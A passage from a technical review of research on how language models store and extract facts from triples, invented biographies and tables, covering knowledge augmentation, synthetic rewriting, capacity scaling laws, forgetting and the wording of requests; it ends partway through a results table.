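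Jeon and colleagues point out that reversing a triple requires changing the relation as well as swapping the two names. The reverse of (Ostrenna, capital, Velimar) is (Velimar, capital of, Ostrenna), while (Velimar, capital, Ostrenna) is false. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, still got far better results on reversed questions with a mechanical method. They trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, with names left intact.

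When a model sees a fact only as a triple, what it can recall therefore depends heavily on which name the database puts first. If the author appears only under the book, a model may learn who wrote *Binary* and still be unable to name a book by Michael Crichton. T5 has no advantage here when it is trained to fill in only the object, as He and colleagues trained it. SKILL avoided the problem by hiding either the subject or the object.

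Listing a fact in both directions in the database can also avoid this problem, because the model then trains on both. Wikidata lists some facts this way, so He and colleagues had to select triples whose inverse was missing.

### Medical triples in BERT and BioBERT

The web has plenty of prose about the subjects Wikidata covers. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* used a more specialised source, the US National Library of Medicine's Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies. The researchers extracted 34.2 million relations between 3.4 million concepts and wrote them as short fragments such as "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus." They then continued training two models on these fragments for one pass: BERT, already trained on general text, and BioBERT, already trained on general text and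 4.5 billion words of biomedical text.

The material included 285,818 definitions in ordinary English, along with lists of synonyms, so it was not purely structured. It had only about 100 million words, or fewer than three per relation, while the example fragment takes seven. Many of the triples are therefore probably missing from it.

After fine-tuning on each test's practice examples, the models scored as follows on the two question-answering tests, in per cent:

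| Test | BERT | BERT with UMLS | BioBERT | BioBERT with UMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 50.72 | 53.00 | 52.80 | 54.20 |
| BioASQ | 66.57 | 71.57 | 79.71 | 75.57 |

BERT improved on both tests, while BioBERT improved on one and lost 4 points on the other, BioASQ. On four further tests, such as finding relations in a text, no score changed by more than 2 points. The researchers suggest that BioBERT had already learned most of what UMLS could add. That would explain a lack of improvement but not the loss on BioASQ. Perhaps training on the stilted fragments damaged something BioBERT had learned from prose.

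Both changes on BioASQ may also be noise. The test has 140 questions, so BERT's gain comes to 7 questions and BioBERT's loss to about 6. The researchers averaged five runs, which reduces the randomness from training but not from the choice of test questions.

The study did not include a version of BERT trained on the same amount of ordinary medical prose, so BERT's gain from UMLS could have come from the definitions or from familiarity with medical words. BioBERT, which was trained on prose without any UMLS material, beat BERT by 13 points on BioASQ, compared with the 5 points BERT gained from UMLS. However, BioBERT was trained on 45 times as many words.

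These tests are also a poor measure of prose recall, because the model only has to choose among two or three labels, such as "yes" and "no". In a separate experiment, the researchers put parts of the UMLS graph in a LLaMA model's prompt. The model then switched from a wrong "no" to a correct "yes" when asked whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis. But the graph showed only that the drug and the disease belong to the same terminology, which is no evidence that the drug works. Without relevant evidence, the model would have been less likely to answer correctly if it had to name the drug.

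## Invented biographies: how varied wording makes a fact extractable

The models trained on Wikidata and medical triples may already have been trained on prose containing many of the same facts. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by using biographies of 100,000 invented people, which also let them control how the training text stated each fact. They found that a model could memorise every biography yet answer hardly any questions about the people. When the training text gave each person's facts in several wordings and orders, the same kind of model answered nearly all the questions. They call this variation knowledge augmentation.

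### Six facts about each person

Each biography consisted of six sentences, with one fact in each:

| Attribute | Example sentence | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | 67,200 |
| Birth city | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | 200 |
| University | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | 300 |
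| Major | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | 100 |
| Employer | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | 263 |
| City of work | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | set by the employer |

A program drew the name and the first five attributes independently at random, while the city of work was always the location of the employer's headquarters. It also picked each sentence from about 50 templates, so another person's birthday might appear as an "annual celebration".

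In the simplest version, each person had one biography, with the sentences in the order shown and the full name only in the first sentence. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model, built like GPT-2, from scratch on about 540 passes through these biographies. After training, when given a biography up to an attribute, the model predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time, so it had stored the facts.

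Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model on six questions about each person in one half of the group, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the attribute exactly.

### From 9.7% to 96.6%

The researchers repeated the experiment with more varied biographies. They kept the model and the number of training steps the same:

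| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five random orders of the same six sentences | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% overstates how well the model did on most attributes. It is an average over all six, and the model got 33% of the birth dates right but averaged only about 5% on the other five. A model could beat that on the city of work by always answering "New York, NY", where 13.7% of the employers had their headquarters.

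The improvement did not come from more exposure to each fact. The number of training steps was fixed, so a model trained on five biographies per person saw each biography only about 108 times, and each fact about as often as before.

Longer training on unvaried text didn't help either. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a larger model, with 682 million parameters, for 1,350 passes over single biographies and tried many fine-tuning settings. The model learned the answers about people in the practice half almost perfectly but still failed on the test questions. Test scores rose only slightly when they froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, so fine-tuning had not simply erased the biographies.

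The stilted templates might have made the task harder, so the researchers also had the first version of Llama write a short biography of each person from the same six facts. Llama varied the order of the facts and added details, such as a promotion or three children. A model trained on one such biography per person answered only 10.0% of the test questions.

### What the model attaches to the name

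A model can memorise a biography without learning about the person. By the time it reaches Anya's employer, it has read her name, birth date, birth city, university and major, and it can use any of these to predict "Meta Platforms". The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities give about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city together almost always identify one person. The model can therefore learn that whoever was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works at Meta, without ever connecting the employer with Anya's name.

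Training penalises wrong predictions, but it doesn't favour the name over other clues that work equally well. The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only the name, so a model that relies on the date and city lacks the clues it needs.

Shuffling the sentences makes those clues unreliable. Anya's employer comes after her birth date in one version of her biography and before it in another. Only her name comes before the employer in every version, so the simplest way to predict the employer reliably is to use her name.

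Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation by examining the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They froze each trained model, fed it biographies and recorded its last layer's state just before each of the six attributes. They then trained a simple classifier to predict every attribute from each of these states, with only a small adjustment to how the model processed its input. If the model had attached the employer to the name, the classifier should be able to predict the employer from the state recorded before the first attribute.

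With one biography in the standard order, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time at the earlier points and 99.5% of the time just before the employer appeared. With five wordings in random orders, it identified all six attributes almost perfectly from the first point, when the model had read little more than the name. The less varied versions fell in between. From the first point, the classifier identified the birth city for 6% of people with a single standard biography, 45% with five wordings alone and 58% with five orders alone.

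The birth date fits this explanation well. In the standard order it always came directly after the name, so the model had only the name to predict it from. It was also the only attribute the model could often give when asked. The model still got two thirds of the dates wrong, perhaps because a question surrounds the name with different words and a correct answer needs the right day, month and year.

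The same reasoning explains why one biography in a random order gave even worse results than one in the standard order. Any given attribute then came first for only a sixth of the people. From the first point, the classifier found the birth city 19% of the time, which is what it would score if it succeeded only when the birth city came next and guessed otherwise. Varying the order between people therefore doesn't help unless the order also varies between biographies of the same person.

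A model that reads a biography up to an attribute has more to go on than the name, since a phrase like "received mentorship" may also be a clue. In a second set of tests, the researchers gave the models only the full name and trained a classifier on the resulting state. Across all the versions, the classifier's accuracy closely followed the models' accuracy on the questions. Fine-tuning on questions thus seems to teach a model to report what it already associates with the name, and to add few new associations.

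If the order of facts varies only partly, a model can still link some facts to the ones that always come before them. In another dataset, the researchers shuffled the facts within each biography but always kept the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major and the employer before the city of work. The classifier predicted the birth city much better once the text had given the birth date. A table whose columns never change order could create similar links.

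Training a model to fill in blanks doesn't always make facts extractable. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a BERT-like version of their model, which sees the words on both sides of a hidden word. Even after training on varied wording, it couldn't answer questions about most attributes, except birth dates and majors. This is probably because the model can guess a hidden word from the words next to it. For example, "WA", the abbreviation for Washington state, is a strong clue to the hidden city "Bellevue". T5 in the SKILL experiments couldn't use this shortcut in the same way, because Moiseev and colleagues hid whole names.

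### Training on questions from the start

A model can also learn to extract facts from single, unvaried biographies if it trains on questions at the same time. From the first training step, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies of all 100,000 people with questions about half of those people. The model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% when the questions came only after the biographies. With the biographies that Llama wrote, it scored 77.7%.

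The model first learned the answers about the people in the practice half from the questions themselves, which helped it memorise their biographies. It memorised the other people's biographies later, and its answers about them improved last. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers.

Questions made up 80% of the tokens in this training, and smaller shares gave worse results, especially with unvaried biographies. Ordinary training data has a much smaller share of questions. Only 2% of Llama's training text came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The 86.6% result therefore shows that early practice with questions can work, but not that typical web text contains enough questions.

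Other researchers reproduced the effect in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025). They trained models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on biographies and questions together, and the models scored about 80% on questions they had never seen. The scoring was looser, though, because it gave credit for partly correct answers.

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) took versions of Llama 3.2, Pythia and Qwen 3 that had already gone through ordinary training, each with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with six facts per person always in the same order. Mixing questions with the biographies beat training on the biographies before the questions by more than 38 percentage points. Models trained either way had stored the biographies and learned the practice answers,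 so they differed in how well they could extract the facts. The extraction failure is therefore not limited to small models trained only on the experiment's own text.

Zhang and colleagues also investigated why mixing works. Each training example pushes the model's internal state for a fact in some direction. They compared the push from a biography with the push from a question about the same fact, using a similarity score where 1 means identical directions. In mixed training, the similarity stayed at about 0.8 to 1.0 for facts that the model later recalled. When the model trained on the questions after the biographies, it stayed below 0.7. Mixed training thus tends to give a fact one internal representation that the model uses for both the biography and the question.

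Another test by Zhang and colleagues matches the earlier finding about names. They trained a classifier to predict a person's occupation from Llama's internal state. Llama was given either the whole biography up to the occupation or only the name and the phrase that introduces the occupation. After mixed training, the classifier was 82% as accurate with the shorter text as with the longer one. After separate training, it was only 48% as accurate, because Llama relied more on the rest of the biography.

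### Varied text about other people

Models read many differently worded biographies of famous people, but few of most obscure people. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether text about famous people helps a model answer questions about obscure ones. They added 100,000 invented "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and kept a single biography for each of the original 100,000 people. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on questions about the original people.

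| Biographies of the people in the test | Without celebrities | With celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, one random order | 4.4% | 86.8% |
| Written by Llama | 10.0% | 76.3% |

The text about the people in the test was the same in both columns, and it made up only a sixth of the biographies once the celebrities were added. The classifiers also found these people's attributes earlier in the text. The varied biographies presumably taught the model to attach facts to names in general, including the names of people it had read about in only one form.

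This result matters more for commercial models than the 9.7% does. Such models have read varied accounts of millions of people, companies and places, so they may be able to extract facts about an obscure person from a single biography. But the benefit depended on the celebrities' biographies having a similar form to those of the people in the test. It was smaller when only the celebrities' biographies were shuffled, or when only one group's biographies repeated the person's full name in every sentence. When Llama wrote both groups' biographies with full names throughout, the score reached 82.2%.

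When the researchers replaced the celebrity biographies with Wikipedia articles and books, which then made up half of the training text, the model's English improved, but it still struggled with questions about the invented people. A database record resembles a celebrity's biography much less than any of the mismatched texts in these tests did, so varied prose about famous people may be less help in answering questions about facts in records.

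### From biographies to triples

All the biographies in these experiments were in English prose, except in one trial where the researchers added French translations and the score rose to about 40%. They didn't train any model on triples, table rows or code, so applying their results to those forms is an inference, and it supports two different conclusions.

Databases usually give a fact in one layout, the condition that led to the 9.7% result. However, a triple always names its subject, and only the relation separates the subject from the object. The model has no birth date or university to rely on, so it has to use the name. In this respect a triple resembles the birth date sentence, which the model learned best.

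Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's versions comes closer to a list of triples. They replaced "he", "she" or "they" with the person's full name in every sentence and otherwise kept the single standard biography unchanged. From the state before the first attribute, the classifier found the birth city for 52% of people, up from 6%. It found more than half of the employers at points where it had previously found about 2%. With two wordings and full names throughout, still in the standard order, it found more than 99% of the employers. Repeating the subject can therefore give much of the benefit of shuffling, although these sentences still followed one another in a single text, unlike separate triples.

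Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested strings that look even more like triples. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations and wrote each fact as a subject, a meaningless marker and an object, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". Facts with the same relation shared a marker, so [X] might stand for "mother", but nothing in the text explained this. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model, on these strings for 20 passes, never varying the wording.

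At that point, the model correctly answered 36% of prompts in ordinary English. The researchers then showed it 50 facts per relation, once each, with an ordinary prompt such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Its accuracy on the other facts rose to 76%. The scoring was generous, because an answer counted if the right name appeared anywhere in the first 50 tokens. But the model didn't give the names when asked unrelated questions, so it had learned what the marker meant. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved considerably.

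Repetition helped in this experiment. For facts about the authors of books, Wu and colleagues compared models that had read the strings different numbers of times before practising on 50 facts. They then tested the models with new wordings of the request:

| Passes over the strings | Correct answers to new wordings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 35% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 98% |

Even a single practice fact, shown eight times, brought the score to about 75%, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's model failed after 1,350 passes and practice on half of the population. At least three differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Wu and colleagues used models already trained on English text, including text about real mothers and authors. Their models had to learn only 500 facts, rather than 600,000. Their strings also contained only the subject and the marker from which to predict the object.

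The last difference fits the findings about names best, but the experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it doesn't explain everything. Their models also knew English, and they still did much worse when the questions came after biographies in a fixed order. A comparison of triples and fixed-order biographies that state the same facts, with the same model and the same amount of practice, would settle the matter, but none of these researchers ran one.

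Later studies of invented facts often vary the wording by design, so they can't show what happens without that variation. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a program writes a new biography at every exposure, putting the attributes in random order and using one of five templates for each. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 200 to 300 short documents for each invented entity in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. It cites Allen-Zhu and Li's results as the reason. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) uses 49 paraphrases of each source document, plus blogs, questions with answers and textbook chapters.

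### Rewriting documents before training

If a developer wants a model to answer questions about a small set of documents, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend creating the missing variety by having a language model rewrite rare but important texts before training. They add that a small model is enough, because rewriting a text doesn't require having learned its facts. Two later projects produced far more varied text than KELM had, although both started from prose.

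Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, started from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then takes two or three of them at a time and writes a text about how they relate to one another in that document. With GPT-4 Turbo, this produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount.

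The researchers continued training Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on these texts, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents without showing it the documents. Its score rose from 39.49% to 56.22%; guessing would give 25%. Training on the original documents alone left the model scoring slightly lower than before the training. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating a narrow set of texts so often harmed its general English, and that the texts stated the facts in too few ways.

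Retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, raised the original model's score to 60.35%, so EntiGraph achieved about 80% of that improvement without any retrieved passages. Adding retrieval to the EntiGraph model raised its score to 62.60%.

Why should rewriting help when it adds no new information? Yang and colleagues give a simplified mathematical account. Suppose a document links A to B in one place and B to C in another. A model that memorises only what it reads learns both links but not the connection between A and C. When EntiGraph picks A and C, the writer spells that connection out. The share of all pairs that the model knows after t rounds of rewriting is then roughly

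p + C (1 − ∑ₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of pairs that the source links directly, and C depends on how many pairs it connects through chains of other names. Some pairs are easier to fill in than others, so the formula divides them into groups, where μ(k) is the share of pairs in group k and aₖ is the chance that one round fills in a given pair from that group. The total rises quickly at first and then levels off at p + C, because rewriting can't supply connections that the source doesn't imply. With suitable values, the formula closely fits the scores at different amounts of text. Part of EntiGraph's gain may therefore come from spelling out connections rather than restating the same fact in new words.

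Yang and colleagues found that simple paraphrases of the documents helped much less, but they generated only 38 million tokens of them, about 29 times the original text. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated far more text from 200 short Wikipedia passages, with up to 3,200 rewrites per passage, or about 4,000 times the original amount. They used seven fixed prompts to have a model write such things as a mind map, a case study, a discussion between two readers or an explanation in a teacher's style.

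They used Qwen2.5-7B both to write the texts and to learn from them, and tested it on 974 questions about the passages without showing it the passages:

| Training texts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.31% |
| Repetitive rewrites from a specially trained model (SEAL) | 74.23% |
| Paraphrases | 86.86% |
| Questions and answers | 89.63% |
| All seven kinds of rewriting (SPA) | 91.27% |

With the passages in its prompt, the original model scored 91.38%, so after training on enough rewritten text, the model could answer from memory almost as well as it could by reading. Paraphrases alone came within 5 points of that, so they may have done poorly in Yang and colleagues' experiment partly because there was less text. The questions also differ. Those about the Wikipedia passages ask for a short phrase from a passage, while those about the longer documents often require understanding the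 whole text. On the questions about longer documents, Tang and colleagues reached 57.03% with 455 million tokens, just above EntiGraph, and generated the text with a model that costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

SEAL scored low even though the model in the table had as many tokens to learn from as the others, which shows that the amount of text isn't enough on its own. SEAL's developers had trained the model that writes the texts by rewarding it for texts that improved test scores. This worked well for small amounts of text, but at larger amounts the output became highly repetitive and the scores stopped rising.

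More kinds of rewriting did not always help, however. With 22 million tokens in total, each of the seven instructions on its own gave between 78.95% and 85.52%, and all seven together gave 87.68%. But two of them together, one to state the implications of a passage and one to write questions with answers, gave 88.19%. The test also uses questions, so some of the benefit probably comes from practice with questions during training, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training.

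## How repetition and model size limit recall

In the SPA experiment, thousands of rewrites gave the model varied wording but also thousands of exposures to each fact. A row in a data file may appear in the training data only once or twice. Whether a model can store such a row depends on the model's size, the number of exposures and what else it trains on. Even a model that has stored the row may be unable to answer a question about it.

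### Memorising a company register

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models directly on Wikidata triples and a table of 10 million Chinese companies, with 22 columns such as founding date, legal representative and longitude.

Each cell of the table became a separate training example. A program put the company's name and the column heading into a fixed phrase, roughly "In the company information table, the 'Longitude' of the company X is:", and the model had to supply the value. This is presumably easier than learning from a raw row, where the heading may be thousands of lines away. The test used the same phrase as the training, so the results measure whether the model stored the values, not whether it could recall them in prose.

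The models had between 20 million and 500 million parameters, and most started from random weights. Lu and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn while reproducing at least 95% of them exactly.

For a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity rose linearly with the number of parameters, excluding token embeddings. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters also predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million. For Wikidata at 100 passes, the line gives about 67 parameters per triple. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters would hold about 15 million triples, and all 15 billion triples in Wikidata would require about 1 trillion parameters. The last figure is a large extrapolation, to a model more than 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment.

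Capacity also rose with the number of passes, E, but with diminishing returns:

C = C* − α e^(−βE)

Here C* is the most facts the model can ever hold, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes. A model given 10% more facts than C* could not memorise them to the 95% standard even in 3,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could memorise almost nothing accurately.

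The 35-pass minimum doesn't seem to apply to large models. Lu and colleagues measured it on models with 44 million and 69 million parameters. He and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which could recite most of its triples after seeing each one at most about six times on average. Size is the most likely explanation, because Chang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version. Further training on ordinary text did not make either version learn more per exposure.

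### Facts that a model can guess

Lu and colleagues also tested models on companies that were missing from the training data. For most columns, the models got some answers exactly right. A 500-million-parameter model trained on 4.3 million facts got about 30% right when it started from random weights and 33% when it had already gone through ordinary training.

The models used patterns in the companies' names. For example, if a name mentions the city of Zhangjiajie, a model can estimate the company's longitude well from other companies there. A fruit shop probably has registered capital of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and an investment company 10 million to 1 billion. As the number of training facts D grew, the loss on unseen facts fell along a power law, L = k·D^α with a negative α, so each doubling of the data reduced the loss by the same proportion.

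A correct answer is weak evidence that a particular row was in the training data. Even if one company's row is removed, a model could guess its contents from the other rows.

The columns that models could guess best were also the ones they memorised most easily. Models memorised a company's type and its type code better when they learned the two together. But learning both to name a company's legal representative and to name the company from its representative took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Listing every fact in both directions helps with reversed questions, but it therefore uses more of a model's capacity.

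### How many triples fit in a billion parameters

Triples differ in how much information they hold, so a count of them is only a rough measure of capacity. In a sequel to their work on biographies, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity in bits. A fact with V equally likely values takes log₂V bits, so a birth city drawn from 200 takes 7.6. The random facts about one invented person come to

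log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

The factors are the number of possible pronouns (two) and the number of possible values for each attribute except the city of work, which follows from the employer. The researchers used a model's loss on the facts, not the surrounding words, to estimate how many of these bits it had stored.

In one study, researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter.

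These rates give an estimate for a model with 1 billion parameters:

| Object of the triple | Bits per triple | Triples stored at 1,000 exposures | Triples stored at 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 200 countries | 7.6 | about 260 million | about 130 million |
| One of a million names | 19.9 | about 100 million | about 50 million |

The estimate is somewhat too high because it leaves out the space needed for the subjects' names. Lu and colleagues' fitted line gives only 15 million triples at 100 passes. Part of the difference may come from their stricter standard, which requires 95% of answers to be exactly right, and from Wikidata objects that hold more than 20 bits.

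Both methods give an estimated capacity of at least tens of millions of triples for a billion-parameter model. He et al. used 46 million triples, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters should have ample space for them. Too few exposures to each triple are more likely to limit such a model's recall than too few parameters.

Rarely repeated text elsewhere in the training data can greatly reduce how much useful information a model stores. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored only about a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the filler. With 300 exposures to each fact, they stored a third as much as without the filler. Filler that repeated biographies of the same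 1,000 people did not reduce the amount stored.

Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial number of a random product as an example of useless information on the web. Data files are full of entries like this, so a large file of one-off records may be hard to memorise and may also interfere with learning other rare facts.

The models lost much less capacity when every useful biography began with a special marker. At 100 exposures, they then lost only half. The researchers compare the marker to a website's name at the top of a page. The fixed layout of a reliable database might have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

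### Stored facts that fail when the question changes

Allen-Zhu and Li also measured capacity when each person had only one biography, with fixed wording and order, repeated for 1,000 passes. The models again stored almost 2 bits per parameter. But their earlier experiments had shown that models can extract almost none of the facts in such biographies, even after 1,350 passes.

Models trained on varied biographies could extract nearly everything they had stored, except right at the limit of their capacity, where the number of correct answers fell by a factor of about 1.2. This suggests that when a model has too many facts to learn, its ability to answer questions in a new form declines first.

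Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, tested this more directly. They invented random names, paired each with a random digit from 0 to 9 and wrote every pair in two sentence templates. Instead of training a whole model, they kept its original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights. They then asked for the digit in several ways. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the percentages of correct answers were:

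| Facts in training | Direct question | Paraphrased question | Relation reworded | Names not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96.5 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 11.1 |
| 2,048 | 94.8 | 80.4 | 76.2 | 9.9 |
| 8,192 | 66.6 | 42.9 | 37.4 | 10.3 |
| 28,672 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 10.9 | 9.8 |

Paraphrasing the questions lowered the score by 12 points with 512 facts and by 24 points with 8,192. With 28,672 facts the gap nearly disappeared, but only because the model could hardly answer the direct questions either (guessing would give 10%).

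Wang and colleagues explain the errors as a result of limited memory. Suppose there are K possible answers and the model has r bits of memory per fact. The share of wrong answers, D, must then satisfy

log₂K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) ≤ r

where h(D) = −D log₂D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Recalling a digit perfectly takes log₂10, or 3.32 bits. With only 1.6 bits per fact, a model must get at least 27.5% of the digits wrong on average, however cleverly it uses its memory.

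The mathematics of limited storage capacity is sound, but it probably doesn't explain the errors in a test with Qwen3-8B and 8,192 facts. The model answered 29.6% of the direct questions correctly with the smallest adapter and 89.5% with the largest, so adapter size mattered. But the 8,192 digits to be learned amount to only about 27,000 bits, and even the smallest adapter, with roughly 3 million parameters, had far more space than it needed at anything near 2 bits per parameter. A more likely cause is too little training, since each fact had only 20 exposures, and a larger adapter may learn faster. Wang and colleagues treat adapter size as only a rough stand-in for memory.

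### What a model forgets between exposures

In these experiments the exposures came close together, whereas in ordinary training billions of tokens of other text may separate them. Chang and colleagues measured how quickly OLMo lost what it had gained from their invented passages. Let R be the share of the gain in log probability that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. It fell by about the same amount each time t grew tenfold:

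R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

Between step 100 and step 1,000, the partly trained 7-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of the gain (a ≈ 0.25) when the passage had appeared ten times in identical form.

Each exposure to an identical passage raised the probability of the right words more than exposure to a reworded one did, but the model tended to forget what it learned from identical passages faster. By step 2,000 the two methods had produced similar gains. The difference in the rate of forgetting was small, and it was zero when the researchers tested the most heavily trained version of the model on paraphrased sentences.

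If the same trend continues, the gain from identical repeats disappears after about 100 billion tokens of other text. Chang and colleagues call the longest useful gap between exposures the "learnability threshold". If a fact always recurs after a longer gap, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long it trains. This would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. A record that appears in only one file among trillions of tokens would almost certainly appear too rarely for the model to learn it.

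The figure of 100 billion tokens is uncertain because the researchers trained the model on only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure and extended the trend from there. The estimate also depends on how much text each training step uses, and it fell to about 3 billion tokens when they used a sixteenth as much. They also measured probabilities and did not check which answers the model would give.

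Lu and colleagues found much more drastic forgetting when a model trained on one kind of fact and then only on another. They used a 30-million-parameter model, 200,000 company longitudes from the table and 200,000 authors of books from Wikidata. The percentages of facts it could reproduce were:

| Training | Longitudes | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudes only | 20.9 | – |
| Authors only | – | 76.1 |
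| Longitudes, then authors | 0 | 13.1 |
| Authors, then longitudes | 17.7 | 0 |

Training on the second set of facts erased the first. This is an extreme case, since the model was tiny, was trained on more facts than it could store, and never saw the first set again. Developers of commercial models usually mix their training sources, which should reduce the loss. But a model could still lose some facts from a database that appears only early in training.

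### Recognising a fact before producing it

A model that can't produce a fact may still recognise it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each written as ten different sentences. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The researchers repeatedly tested whether the models could name the cure and whether they could say if a proposed cure was right. The models never trained on either kind of question.

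All eight models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the answers themselves. At some points in training, a model judged answers well above chance while producing almost no correct ones. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never closed for the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss kept falling while the gap opened and closed, so it did not reveal the gap.

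The order makes sense because a yes-or-no question already contains both names, so the model only has to detect that they belong together. For an open question, it must pick one name from all possible answers.

Recognition also lasted longer when the researchers continued training the models on unrelated facts. The ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off well above zero. Zero scores like those in the experiment by Lu and colleagues may therefore overstate how much a model has forgotten, since their test required the model to produce the exact value.

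The models were fine-tuned on these facts in varied sentences, so the results may not hold for rows in a data file. Davidson and colleagues came closer to testing structured data when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Websites publish many of these figures in tables, though news reports also give some in prose.

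For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The models generally did better on recent events and on subjects that the web covers more fully. They could neither produce nor recognise figures with thin coverage, could only recognise those with somewhat more, and could do both for those with the most. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows how often each figure appeared in training, so the link between exposure and performance is an inference.

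A model that fails every open question about a fact from a database may still be able to confirm the fact for a user who already suspects it. Developers testing whether a model has learned such a fact should therefore ask it to judge proposed answers as well as answer open questions.

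## Learning a fact and learning to answer requests for it

When a model gives a wrong answer about a fact in its training data, it may have stored the fact too weakly or be unable to extract it. These causes are hard to tell apart after ordinary training, because the model learns a fact and its wording together. Jang and colleagues separated them by training a model on several kinds of request before it saw the facts used in the test.

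### The same facts after different preparation

They invented 2,000 countries with capitals and trained Pythia-410M, an openly available model with 410 million parameters, in two stages. The first stage used 1,000 of the countries. One copy of the model saw their capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). Another copy saw the same capitals in five request forms, which are wordings or layouts through which someone can ask for a fact:

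- the statement
- a key followed by a value ("Capital of A: B.")
- a question with its answer
- the same question and answer as an exchange between a user and an assistant
- an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B.")

Both copies received the same amount of text. In the second stage, they trained on the other 1,000 countries, this time with identical text. Each new capital appeared about eleven times, always in the statement, scattered among sentences from Wikipedia. Any later difference between the copies therefore had to come from the first stage.

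The researchers then asked for 300 of the new capitals in eight ways. Apart from the statement, neither copy had seen any of these exact forms in training. The percentages of correct answers, averaged over eight runs, were:

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
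| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

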